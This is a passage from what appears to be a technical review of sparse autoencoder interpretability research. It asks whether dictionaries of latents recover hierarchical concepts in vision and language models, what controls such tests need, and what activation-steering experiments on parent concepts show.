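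The H-SAE had the opposite problem. Its parents and children fire together by design, because a sub-atom can contribute only when its parent is active. But Grandien and colleagues found that the children were usually no more specific than their parents. For example, one parent responded to environmental scenes and pollution, but its children had no clear connection to that theme, and one had no clear theme at all. This may be partly because an expert selects a sub-atom even when none fits, but those sub-atoms usually fire weakly, and the similarity measure gives weak activations little weight.

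Matching pursuit's atoms may still contain a hierarchy even though its graph is empty. The graph depends on atoms firing together, but the encoder subtracts each atom's contribution before choosing the next, so similar atoms seldom do. Linking latents by a version of cosine similarity produced a graph of about 500 latents, but only 3% of its links passed the abstractness test, and parents fired in only 12% of the cases where their children did. The dominance score was still 0.94, so one good score can be misleading.

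Soft absorption appeared in every method that produced a graph on CLIP. Each method had a positive average correlation but also many parents with a negative one. Both Matryoshka designs fired more consistently overall than the flat SAE, but they still showed soft absorption. The deeper graph also contained near-duplicates. Around 1,700 of its latents overlapped with a sibling on more than half of the images where either fired. Such pairs raise the sibling similarity score without adding new distinctions.

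Some links were wrong in ways these scores can easily miss. One CLIP graph put swimming pools and billiards tables under a single "pool" concept, presumably because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for both. Another graph included angels among the birds.

The broad pattern was similar across all three encoders, so Grandien and colleagues blame SAE training more than the underlying embeddings. They suggest that a less sparse dictionary with consistent parents might be more useful than a sparser one without them. This fits the evidence that the sparsity penalty causes absorption. However, all six SAEs reconstruct embeddings by adding linear atoms, so we can't tell from this comparison whether a curved dictionary would have done better.

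### Latents that fire together but mean different things

Text dictionaries have a related problem. *Tree SAE* examines a latent in GPT-2 small that fires on words about time, such as "today" and "morning". Three other latents seemed to be its children, because it was active whenever they were. Two of them represented more specific kinds of time, but the third fired on words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", where the time latent happened to be weakly active.

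Latents that fire very often cause the same error on a larger scale. One latent fired on 20% of tokens and had no recognizable meaning, but it was active whenever any of its ten supposed children was. Requiring parents and children to fire together therefore tends to favor parents that fire indiscriminately.

*Tree SAE* proposes a second requirement, the reconstruction condition, under which both atoms must point towards the child's concept. To find that concept's direction, $d^*$, one trains a linear probe to separate tokens where the child fires from all other tokens. With every vector at length one, the score for a parent atom $d_p$ and a child atom $d_c$ is

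$$S = \min(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p).$$

Suppose the direction for corgi is $(3u + 2v)/\sqrt{13}$, the parent atom is $u$ and the child atom is $v$. The two dot products are 0.83 and 0.55, so the score is 0.55. If we replace the dog atom with an unrelated, perpendicular one, the score drops to 0, even if its latent fires on every corgi.

A matching direction isn't enough on its own either. For a latent that represents "Monday", an atom for numerical prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe better than the time atom did. The prefix atom passes the direction test, and only the firing patterns show that it is the wrong parent.

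*Tree SAE* compared SAEs by sampling 100 parents from each and counting a parent-child pair as correct if both atoms were among the five closest to the child's probe. Tree SAEs had a clearly lower error rate than top-k, Matryoshka and matching-pursuit SAEs. Within a Tree SAE, the stored links were slightly more accurate than links inferred from joint firing. These results are evidence that training can improve the links, but the test favours Tree SAEs because their loss encourages parent atoms to align with the child's concept.

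The probe can also reject a correct parent. A probe trained to separate corgis from everything else, including other dogs, may use only $v$. The dog atom $u$ is perpendicular to $v$, so it would then score 0, even though Park and colleagues' theory predicts that a parent and its refinement are perpendicular. Whether this happens depends on the probe's training data and the noise in the activations.

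Other work on text also suggests that most containment isn't taxonomic. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) looked at thousands of pairs in which one feature's firing predicted another's. It counted a pair as taxonomic if the two features shared at least half of their top eight examples. By this rule, 99.6% of the 916 links in the network's main scaffold and 95.2% of the 3,409 links outside it were not taxonomic. The rule is strict, and would miss a correct link between "animal" and "dog" if the top examples of "animal" included no dogs. But the paper also examined one feature more closely, for sentence openings such as "Although" and "Despite", and found that only a few of its apparent descendants were real specializations.

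One could ask a language model to judge the pairs, as Luo and colleagues did for their feature forest. This scales well, but the judgments may be unreliable. Zhang and colleagues asked a language model whether the overlap of two latents captured what the latents had in common. It answered yes for 38% of the overlaps that a short rule could describe accurately on new tokens, and for 37% of the others, so its approval barely helped predict whether a description would hold up. A better test is to write a rule for the parent and one for the child, then check both on tokens that the language model hasn't seen.

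### Mapping known concepts into a dictionary

Starting from known concepts gives the clearest picture of what a dictionary loses. Zhang and colleagues tested 1,628 concepts and found that only 0.8% of nested pairs kept their nesting. Most of the concepts were groups of tokens defined by spelling, but some were lists such as weekdays, months, animals and countries. They matched each concept to the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of its tokens.

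Some pairs shared a latent. In another 29% of pairs, neither latent's region contained the other's, and in 30% the broader concept had no suitable latent. The table compares two kinds of pair with a control that replaces the narrower concept with a same-sized random subset of the broader one. It gives percentages and omits the rare pairs whose order was reversed.

| Narrower and broader concept | Nested | Same latent | Neither contains the other | No latent for the broader concept |
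|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-letter prefix and its first letter | 0.3 | 38.2 | 26.8 | 34.3 |
| Random subset of the letter | 0.1 | 64.1 | 1.4 | 34.3 |
| Word list and its group, such as weekdays and time | 12.4 | 20.7 | 59.8 | 6.6 |
| Random subset of the group | 0.8 | 79.0 | 13.4 | 6.6 |

Random subsets, the control, mostly share the broader concept's latent, as expected for groups with no meaning of their own. Real concepts more often have a separate latent, but it is usually in the wrong place. Word lists were nested 12.4% of the time, compared with 0.8% for random subsets, so some of the semantic hierarchy survives, which the overall rate of 0.8% would not show on its own.

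The misplaced latents follow a pattern. A letter's latent usually represents something like "this letter near the start", so tokens beginning with "tw" often activate the latents for both T and W. In one SAE, the latent for W was more selective, so "tw" ended up under W instead of T. The prefix effectively had two parents in the dictionary, but the human hierarchy listed only T.

The amount of hierarchy also depended on sparsity. In one set of top-k SAEs, when 40 latents were active per token, the main latents for a letter fired in 41% of the cases where a narrower latent fired. This rose to 91% with 160 active and 99% with 640. But with 640 active, the typical letter latent fired on at least half the tokens for each of about nine letters. It fired when its children did because it was no longer selective, so comparisons of parent-child firing need dictionaries with the same sparsity and parents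 of similar size.

This study tests isolated tokens and mostly spelling, with a hand-picked 70% threshold. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes a natural extension to a taxonomy with many levels, testing adjacent levels of a biological classification, among other data. It counts a category or a parent-child pair as recovered only if it reaches an F1 score above 0.6 on data not used to choose the latents. This guards well against lucky matches in a large dictionary, but a dictionary could detect both "dog" and "mammal" accurately without recording which belongs above the other.

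### Predicting ancestors that the method has not seen

Researchers who embed taxonomies have long tested their embeddings by holding out relations, as Vendrov and colleagues did with WordNet. The same test could work for dictionaries once some latents have reliable names. One would hide part of the known hierarchy, fit each geometry to the remaining links, and measure how well it predicts the hidden ones. Following chains of known links would be a demanding baseline, since Vendrov and colleagues' order embedding only narrowly beat it.

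A test of direction should ask whether the method ranks "a dog is an animal" above "an animal is a dog". Joint firing gives a less impressive answer than it seems to. By the definition of conditional probability,

$$\frac{P(\text{animal fires} \mid \text{dog fires})}{P(\text{dog fires} \mid \text{animal fires})} = \frac{P(\text{animal fires})}{P(\text{dog fires})}.$$

When conditional probabilities are used to identify the parent, the latent that fires more often will look like the parent, whatever the two latents mean. If animal fires on 2% of inputs and dog on 0.5%, P(animal | dog) is four times P(dog | animal), even if the latents are independent. A hyperbolic layout that puts frequent latents near the centre has the same problem. The test should include a baseline that always calls the more frequent latent the parent. It should also include pairs in which the narrower concept is more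 common, such as "dog" and "canine", since "dog" may well appear more often in ordinary text.

Transitivity needs its own test because links based on a threshold don't guarantee it. Suppose the dog latent fires on 1,000 inputs, and the animal latent fires on 900 of them. The corgi latent fires on 100 inputs, and dog fires on 90 of those. Both links pass a 90% threshold. But the 90 inputs that dog and corgi share could all be among the 100 dog inputs where animal doesn't fire, and animal might not fire on the other 10 corgi inputs either. The graph would then show animal above dog and dog above corgi, although animal never fires with corgi. Absorption could cause this if the corgi latent supplied the animal direction.

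If boxes or cones are nested exactly, a concept's ancestors include all of its parent's ancestors. Trained boxes and cones are nested only approximately, and Ganea and colleagues' cones predicted indirect links poorly after training on direct links alone. A fair evaluation should report accuracy separately for ancestors two, three and more steps away. In a Tree SAE, the gates ensure that when a feature fires, all its ancestors fire too, so the evaluation should check whether distant ancestors also have the right meaning.

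Concepts with several parents should be scored separately too. A tree can recover at most one of WordNet's two parents of "dog", so its recall on that concept can't exceed 50%. The graphs that Grandien and colleagues built allow several parents per concept. Dividing their links by the number of latents that have a parent gives an average of about 1.5 parents per child for the top-k SAE and 2.1 for the Matryoshka SAE with nested activity levels. Each child in the H-SAE has exactly one parent by design. Some of the extra links will be wrong, so the evaluation should penalize false parents as well as missing ones. A "pet dog" latent should be under both "pet" and "dog", but not under every latent that is active in sentences about pets.

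### What the scores have to beat

A score means little until we know what the same method would get without a real hierarchy. One control is to shuffle the concepts among the tree's nodes, keeping its shape, and repeat the whole fitting procedure. If a hyperbolic layout fits the shuffled tree as well as the real one, its low distortion reflects the capacity of the space rather than the concepts. The shuffle needs care because nested word lists alone can produce a positive result, as they did in Park and colleagues' orthogonality test.

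*TaxoSAE* (2026) uses a similar control for a dictionary. It compares latents selected for their response to each taxonomy entry with latents assigned arbitrarily, using one fixed assignment and three random ones. Repeating the random assignment matters because a single draw could be unusually good or bad. The difference between the selected and arbitrary latents shows how much the selection contributes, although random latents are easy to beat if most of them are unrelated to the taxonomy.

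A harder comparison replaces each proposed parent with an unrelated latent that fires about equally often, then applies the same test. Zhang and colleagues did this for their pairs of nested latents. When the broader latent fired on less than 1% of tokens, 70% of the pairs were cases of hypernymy. None of the frequency-matched controls passed the same test, so the broader latent's frequency alone doesn't explain the 70%. When the broader latent fired on more than 10% of tokens, only 3% of the real pairs passed.

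It also helps to run the method on data with no hierarchy. Zhang and colleagues trained SAEs on partly overlapping clusters in two dimensions, with no parent-child relations in the labels. Latent regions for inner clusters covered 92–95% of their outer neighbours, while those for outer clusters covered 70–73% of their inner neighbours. This asymmetry came from the positions of the clusters, but a researcher who saw only the firing patterns might have taken the inner clusters for parents.

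Finally, the same procedure should be run on a language model with random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, a 2025 paper by Heap, Lawson and colleagues that Zhang and colleagues cite, gives the reason in its title. An untrained model's activations still depend on which tokens are in the text, and common tokens still outnumber rare ones. An SAE could therefore find nested firing patterns that come from spelling or word frequency rather than learned concepts. Only the improvement from the untrained to the trained model would be evidence of a learned hierarchy.

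These controls matter more when comparing geometries, because a flexible geometry can fit both the real tree and a shuffled one better than a flat list does. Suppose a flat method recovers 60% of held-out ancestors on the real tree and 20% on shuffled trees, while a hyperbolic method recovers 70% and 40%. The hyperbolic method scores higher on the real tree, but it beats its own control by 30 points, compared with 40 for the flat method. To be convincing, it would have to improve more on the real tree than on shuffled ones.

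## Whether models use the hierarchies that dictionaries display

A recovered tree can outperform shuffled-tree and untrained-model baselines and still describe information that the model never uses. Even if a probe can predict from the activation for "Tokyo" that Tokyo is in Japan, later layers may not use that information, or may use another copy of it. Apollo Research's *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* warns that a powerful enough probe can find structure the model cannot use. The usual test is to change the activation and check whether the model's predictions change as the hierarchy implies.

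### Reading a parent and changing it

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata and colleagues did both on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Their hierarchies covered locations, persons, organizations, organisms and research topics. Every item had one parent. The researchers kept only relations that the model got right in a multiple-choice question.

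They start from the activation $s$ at the last token of the child's name. A linear map approximates how the model gets from there to its representation $o$ of the parent at a later layer:

$$o \approx W s + b .$$

They calculate $W$ from the derivatives of the model's own computation, averaged over eight examples. Running a simplified version of the map backwards turns each parent's representation into a direction $v$ in the child's activation space. The predicted parent of Tokyo is the one whose direction has the largest dot product with Tokyo's activation. To change the parent from Japan to France, they edit the activation $h$ at every layer:

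$$h \leftarrow h + \beta\,\|h\|\,(v_{\text{France}} - v_{\text{Japan}}),$$

where $\beta$ is about 0.1. Steering succeeds if the model then gives France a higher probability than Japan.

Sakata and colleagues held out whole branches. For locations, they fitted the map on Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested it on Asia and Africa. The map has to generalize to the held-out branches, although computing a direction for a new parent still requires some of its children. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over the five domains.

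| Method | Correct parent | Steering success |
|---|---|---|
| Average activation of a parent's children | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Child-to-parent map | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| Random directions of the same length | – | 0.0014 |

The support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, even had an advantage, because its training data included part of the test set. Shuffling the parent labels reduced the map's accuracy to 0.007, so the map does more than separate lower levels from higher ones.

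The steering score is lenient because the new parent only has to overtake the old one. When Sakata and colleagues ranked all the answer options in a related test, the new parent came first in 31% of cases, up from 1% before the edit. The edits also made 21% of previously correct answers wrong when applied to items with a third, unrelated parent, compared with 19% for the support vector machine.

### Where reading and steering come apart

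The next table uses only examples that all four models answered correctly.

| Domain | Llama 3.1 8B, correct parent | Llama 3.1 8B, steering | Qwen3 14B, correct parent | Qwen3 14B, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.53 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Persons | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Organizations | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
| Organisms | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

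The map identifies an organism's parent slightly better in Qwen3 14B than in Llama 3.1 8B, but steering works less than a quarter as often in Qwen. For research topics, steering is weak in both models. Evaluating a dictionary only on how well it recovers parents would not reveal these differences in steering.

Low steering success can result from an edit that is too weak or in the wrong place, so it doesn't prove that a model ignores the hierarchy. On Llama 3.1 8B, editing only layers 1–10 gave a success rate of 0.40, but editing only layers 12–21 gave 0.04. The model may have already copied the information to other tokens by the later layers. If so, an SAE trained on the child's token at layer 15 could display a parent that later layers no longer read from that position.

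Steering success also depends on the form of the question. When Sakata and colleagues replaced the multiple-choice questions with sentences to complete, such as "Paris is part of", average steering success on Llama 3.1 8B rose from 0.56 to about 0.80, while accuracy at identifying parents hardly changed. Success for the simple averaging method also rose, from 0.16 to about 0.55. Much of the increase therefore came from the prompt.

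Steering directions are also more specific than reading directions. With one map for all domains and levels, accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.75 to 0.66 and steering success fell from 0.56 to 0.36. Maps trained on one domain often identified parents in another but steered the model poorly there. A single hyperbolic layout for all concepts could therefore help researchers read a hierarchy even if the layout doesn't match any one structure that the model uses.

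These directions came from labelled pairs rather than a dictionary. Diera and Scherp (2026) used SAE latents in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* They trained probes to recognize semantic relations between two words in a sentence, then switched off the latents that mattered most to each probe. Hypernymy was hard to suppress, which suggests that many latents carry it redundantly. The reverse relation, from general to specific, depended on fewer latents and was easier to disrupt. But they measured the effect on the probe's output, not on the model's predictions, so the experiment shows which latents carry information that a probe can read, but not whether the model uses it.

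### Whether higher ancestors follow an edited parent

A model could store "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Tokyo is in Asia" as unrelated facts. To test this, Sakata and colleagues edited only the direct parent, such as Tokyo's country, and then asked about higher ancestors. If the model connects these facts, it should still place Tokyo in Eastern Asia and Asia after an edit moves it from Japan to China, but in Western Europe and Europe after an edit moves it to France.

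The table gives success rates for Llama 3.1 8B. In the first two columns of results, the old and new parents share a grandparent, so the grandparent should stay the same. In the last two, both the parent and the grandparent should change.

| Domain | Parent changes | Grandparent stays | Parent changes | Grandparent changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.42 | 0.85 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Research topics | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
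| Persons | 0.64 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.71 |
| Organizations | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| Organisms | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The results for organisms are almost exactly what a tree requires, while research topics barely respond. For locations, Sakata and colleagues also tested moves to another continent. The new country overtook the old one in 30% of cases, the new region in 56% and the new continent in 63%.

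The high rates for unchanged grandparents are weak evidence, because an edit that does nothing also leaves the grandparent unchanged. Without any edit, the corresponding rates across the four models ranged from 0.59 to 1.00. The required changes are more informative, since they rarely occurred without an edit. Averaged over domains and levels, the child-to-parent map produced the required change in 30–45% of cases, depending on the model, and the support vector machine did so in 16–30%. In 86% of the failed changes on Llama 3.1 8B, the edit left the model's top answer unchanged.

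The model's answer about the grandparent often changed when its answer about the parent did not. Among the 28 persons, 71% got the new grandparent but only 4% got the new parent, so in at least 67% of cases only the higher-level answer changed. Grandparents also changed more often than parents for all five domains in all four models. The edit therefore can't be working mainly by changing the parent and letting the model infer the rest. More likely, the difference between two parents on different branches already contains the difference between the branches. That would fit Park and colleagues' theory, in which the vector for a specific concept includes the vectors for the broader concepts above it. Part of the gap may also come from the questions, because each level has its own prompt and answer options.

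### Why a good fit can't identify the geometry

Suppose a hyperbolic dictionary reproduced the activations well. It would be tempting to conclude that the model's own geometry is hyperbolic, but the same success is available in flat coordinates. Alvarado (2026), in *What Survives Composition?*, notes that the exponential map pairs every point of flat space with exactly one point of hyperbolic space, smoothly in both directions. If a decoder $g$ reconstructs activations from hyperbolic points $y$, then

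$$g(y) = (g \circ \exp_0)(\log_0 y),$$

so a decoder that takes the flat vectors $\log_0 y$ and applies $g \circ \exp_0$ gives identical reconstructions. Apart from rounding, no information is lost in either direction. Distances do change, but a function that computes hyperbolic distance can take flat coordinates as its input.

Flat coordinates have some of the same ambiguity. Park and colleagues had to choose how to measure angles at the output layer, and *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces* (2026) points out that the same choice arises at hidden layers. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) finds that nonlinear networks can also compute the same function with different geometries.

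In *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?*, Byrman, Das and colleagues (2026) studied four methods for matching images with captions, all of which apply an exponential map to the output of an ordinary network. Removing the map after training changed average classification accuracy by at most 0.09 percentage points. They then trained flat versions with the same hierarchy losses. Compared with the originals, these scored about as well and placed general and specific items at the same distances from the centre.

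Training had pushed the curvature to the lowest value allowed, so the embeddings used an almost flat part of hyperbolic space. The result shows that neither a high score nor a neat ordering by radius is enough to establish that a model uses curvature, though stronger curvature could still help.

### Evidence that could separate the geometries

One way to choose between equally accurate accounts is to prefer the one with the shorter description length, which is the number of bits needed to store the dictionary, the latents for each activation and the remaining errors. The tree adds little to this total. In a dictionary of 65,536 atoms, naming an atom's parent takes 16 bits, while storing an atom with 4,096 coordinates at 16 bits each takes 65,536 bits. A hyperbolic dictionary therefore can't save much by making parent links unnecessary. It would have to use fewer coordinates, less precision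 or fewer latents. Transformers also write by addition and read with linear maps, so the total for a curved account must include the bits needed to specify the conversion to and from flat coordinates at each step.

A geometry can also help a method generalize from limited data. Alvarado distinguishes between predicting a missing link between known concepts, placing a new concept, and generalizing to a whole held-out branch. The usual WordNet tests of hyperbolic embeddings measure how well they predict missing links, while Sakata and colleagues' linear maps passed a version of the held-out branch test. The natural comparison would be to fit a hyperbolic map with the same number of parameters to the same branches and test it on the held-out ones.

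The third kind of evidence comes from moving activations along the paths that a geometry treats as shortest. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) did this for ordered concepts in Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a curve through the average activations for the days of the week. When they moved along the curve from one day to another, the model's answers passed through the days in order. When they moved along a straight line between the same endpoints, probability jumped between days that aren't adjacent. Averaged over days, months, letters and ages, outputs along the curve were 2.8 times closer to the model's normal outputs than outputs along the straight line.

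Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of answers. The paths they found were closer to the fitted curves than to straight lines. This is better evidence than fit alone because the model's outputs don't depend on which coordinates we use to describe its activations. However, they tested cycles, sequences and grids, not taxonomies.

A similar experiment could compare paths between sibling concepts. Put mammal at the centre, with dog and cat at distance $r$ from it and at right angles. Using Alvarado's formulas, the flat and hyperbolic midpoints are at distances

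$$m_{\text{flat}} = \frac{r}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad m_{\text{hyp}} = \tanh^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tanh r}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

from mammal. For $r = 3$, these are 2.12 and 0.87. Mapped back to flat coordinates, the hyperbolic midpoint keeps about 21% of what distinguishes each animal from mammals in general, while the flat midpoint keeps 50%. If the hyperbolic path is the natural one, the model's answers halfway along it should suit an unspecified mammal. Answers on the straight path should look more like a mixture of dog and cat, or like neither.

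### What each position predicts for a parent edit

If concepts combine as flat dictionaries assume, an edit should change a concept's ancestors only when it includes them. Replacing the whole Japan vector with the whole France vector should therefore also replace Asia with Europe, which is broadly what Sakata and colleagues observed. If we instead replace only the part that distinguishes Japan from its neighbours with the part that distinguishes France from its neighbours, the model should still place Tokyo in Asia, even though France is in Europe. Nobody appears to have tested this second prediction.

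Dictionaries with a built-in tree imply a different result when a parent is removed. Suppose we subtract only mammal from an activation that contains mammal and a refinement for dog. In a flat dictionary, the refinement is an independent term, so it should keep its effect on the model's answers. In a Tree SAE, the dog latent can't fire without its parent. If that gate reflects something the model does, the refinement should lose most of its effect once mammal is gone. Otherwise, the gate is only a convenient rule for organizing the dictionary. No one has made this comparison on a trained tree dictionary either.

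On the hyperbolic view, an edit from one concept to another should pass through their nearest common ancestor, and its length should be roughly proportional to the number of links it crosses. In the location hierarchy, Japan is two links from China and six from France, so the move to France should be about three times as long as the move to China. In a flat tree with equal, perpendicular links, the ratio should be $\sqrt{3}$, or about 1.7. To avoid assuming either geometry, we could measure length by how much the model's outputs change along the shortest path. Apollo Research similarly suggests that tree distance between features might measure how much the later computation on them differs. Zhang, Ma and colleagues have steered a language model along hyperbolic paths, but their probe tracked uncertainty rather than parents.

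The strictest prediction comes from treating categories as nested regions. If France lies inside Europe, every edit that moves Tokyo into France must also move it into Europe, though an edit could move it into Europe without reaching France. Sakata and colleagues' averages are consistent with this, since grandparents changed more often than parents in every domain and model. But averages can hide exceptions, so the prediction needs to be checked item by item, by testing whether the model accepts each ancestor rather than which of two labels it prefers.

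Concepts with several parents would provide another test. If "pet" and "dog" are separate directions or overlapping regions, removing "pet" from the activation for a pet dog should leave "dog" and "animal" in place. A tree that places "pet dog" only under "pet" would wrongly predict that the "dog" information depends on "pet". Sakata and colleagues used hierarchies with one parent per item, so their results don't cover this case.
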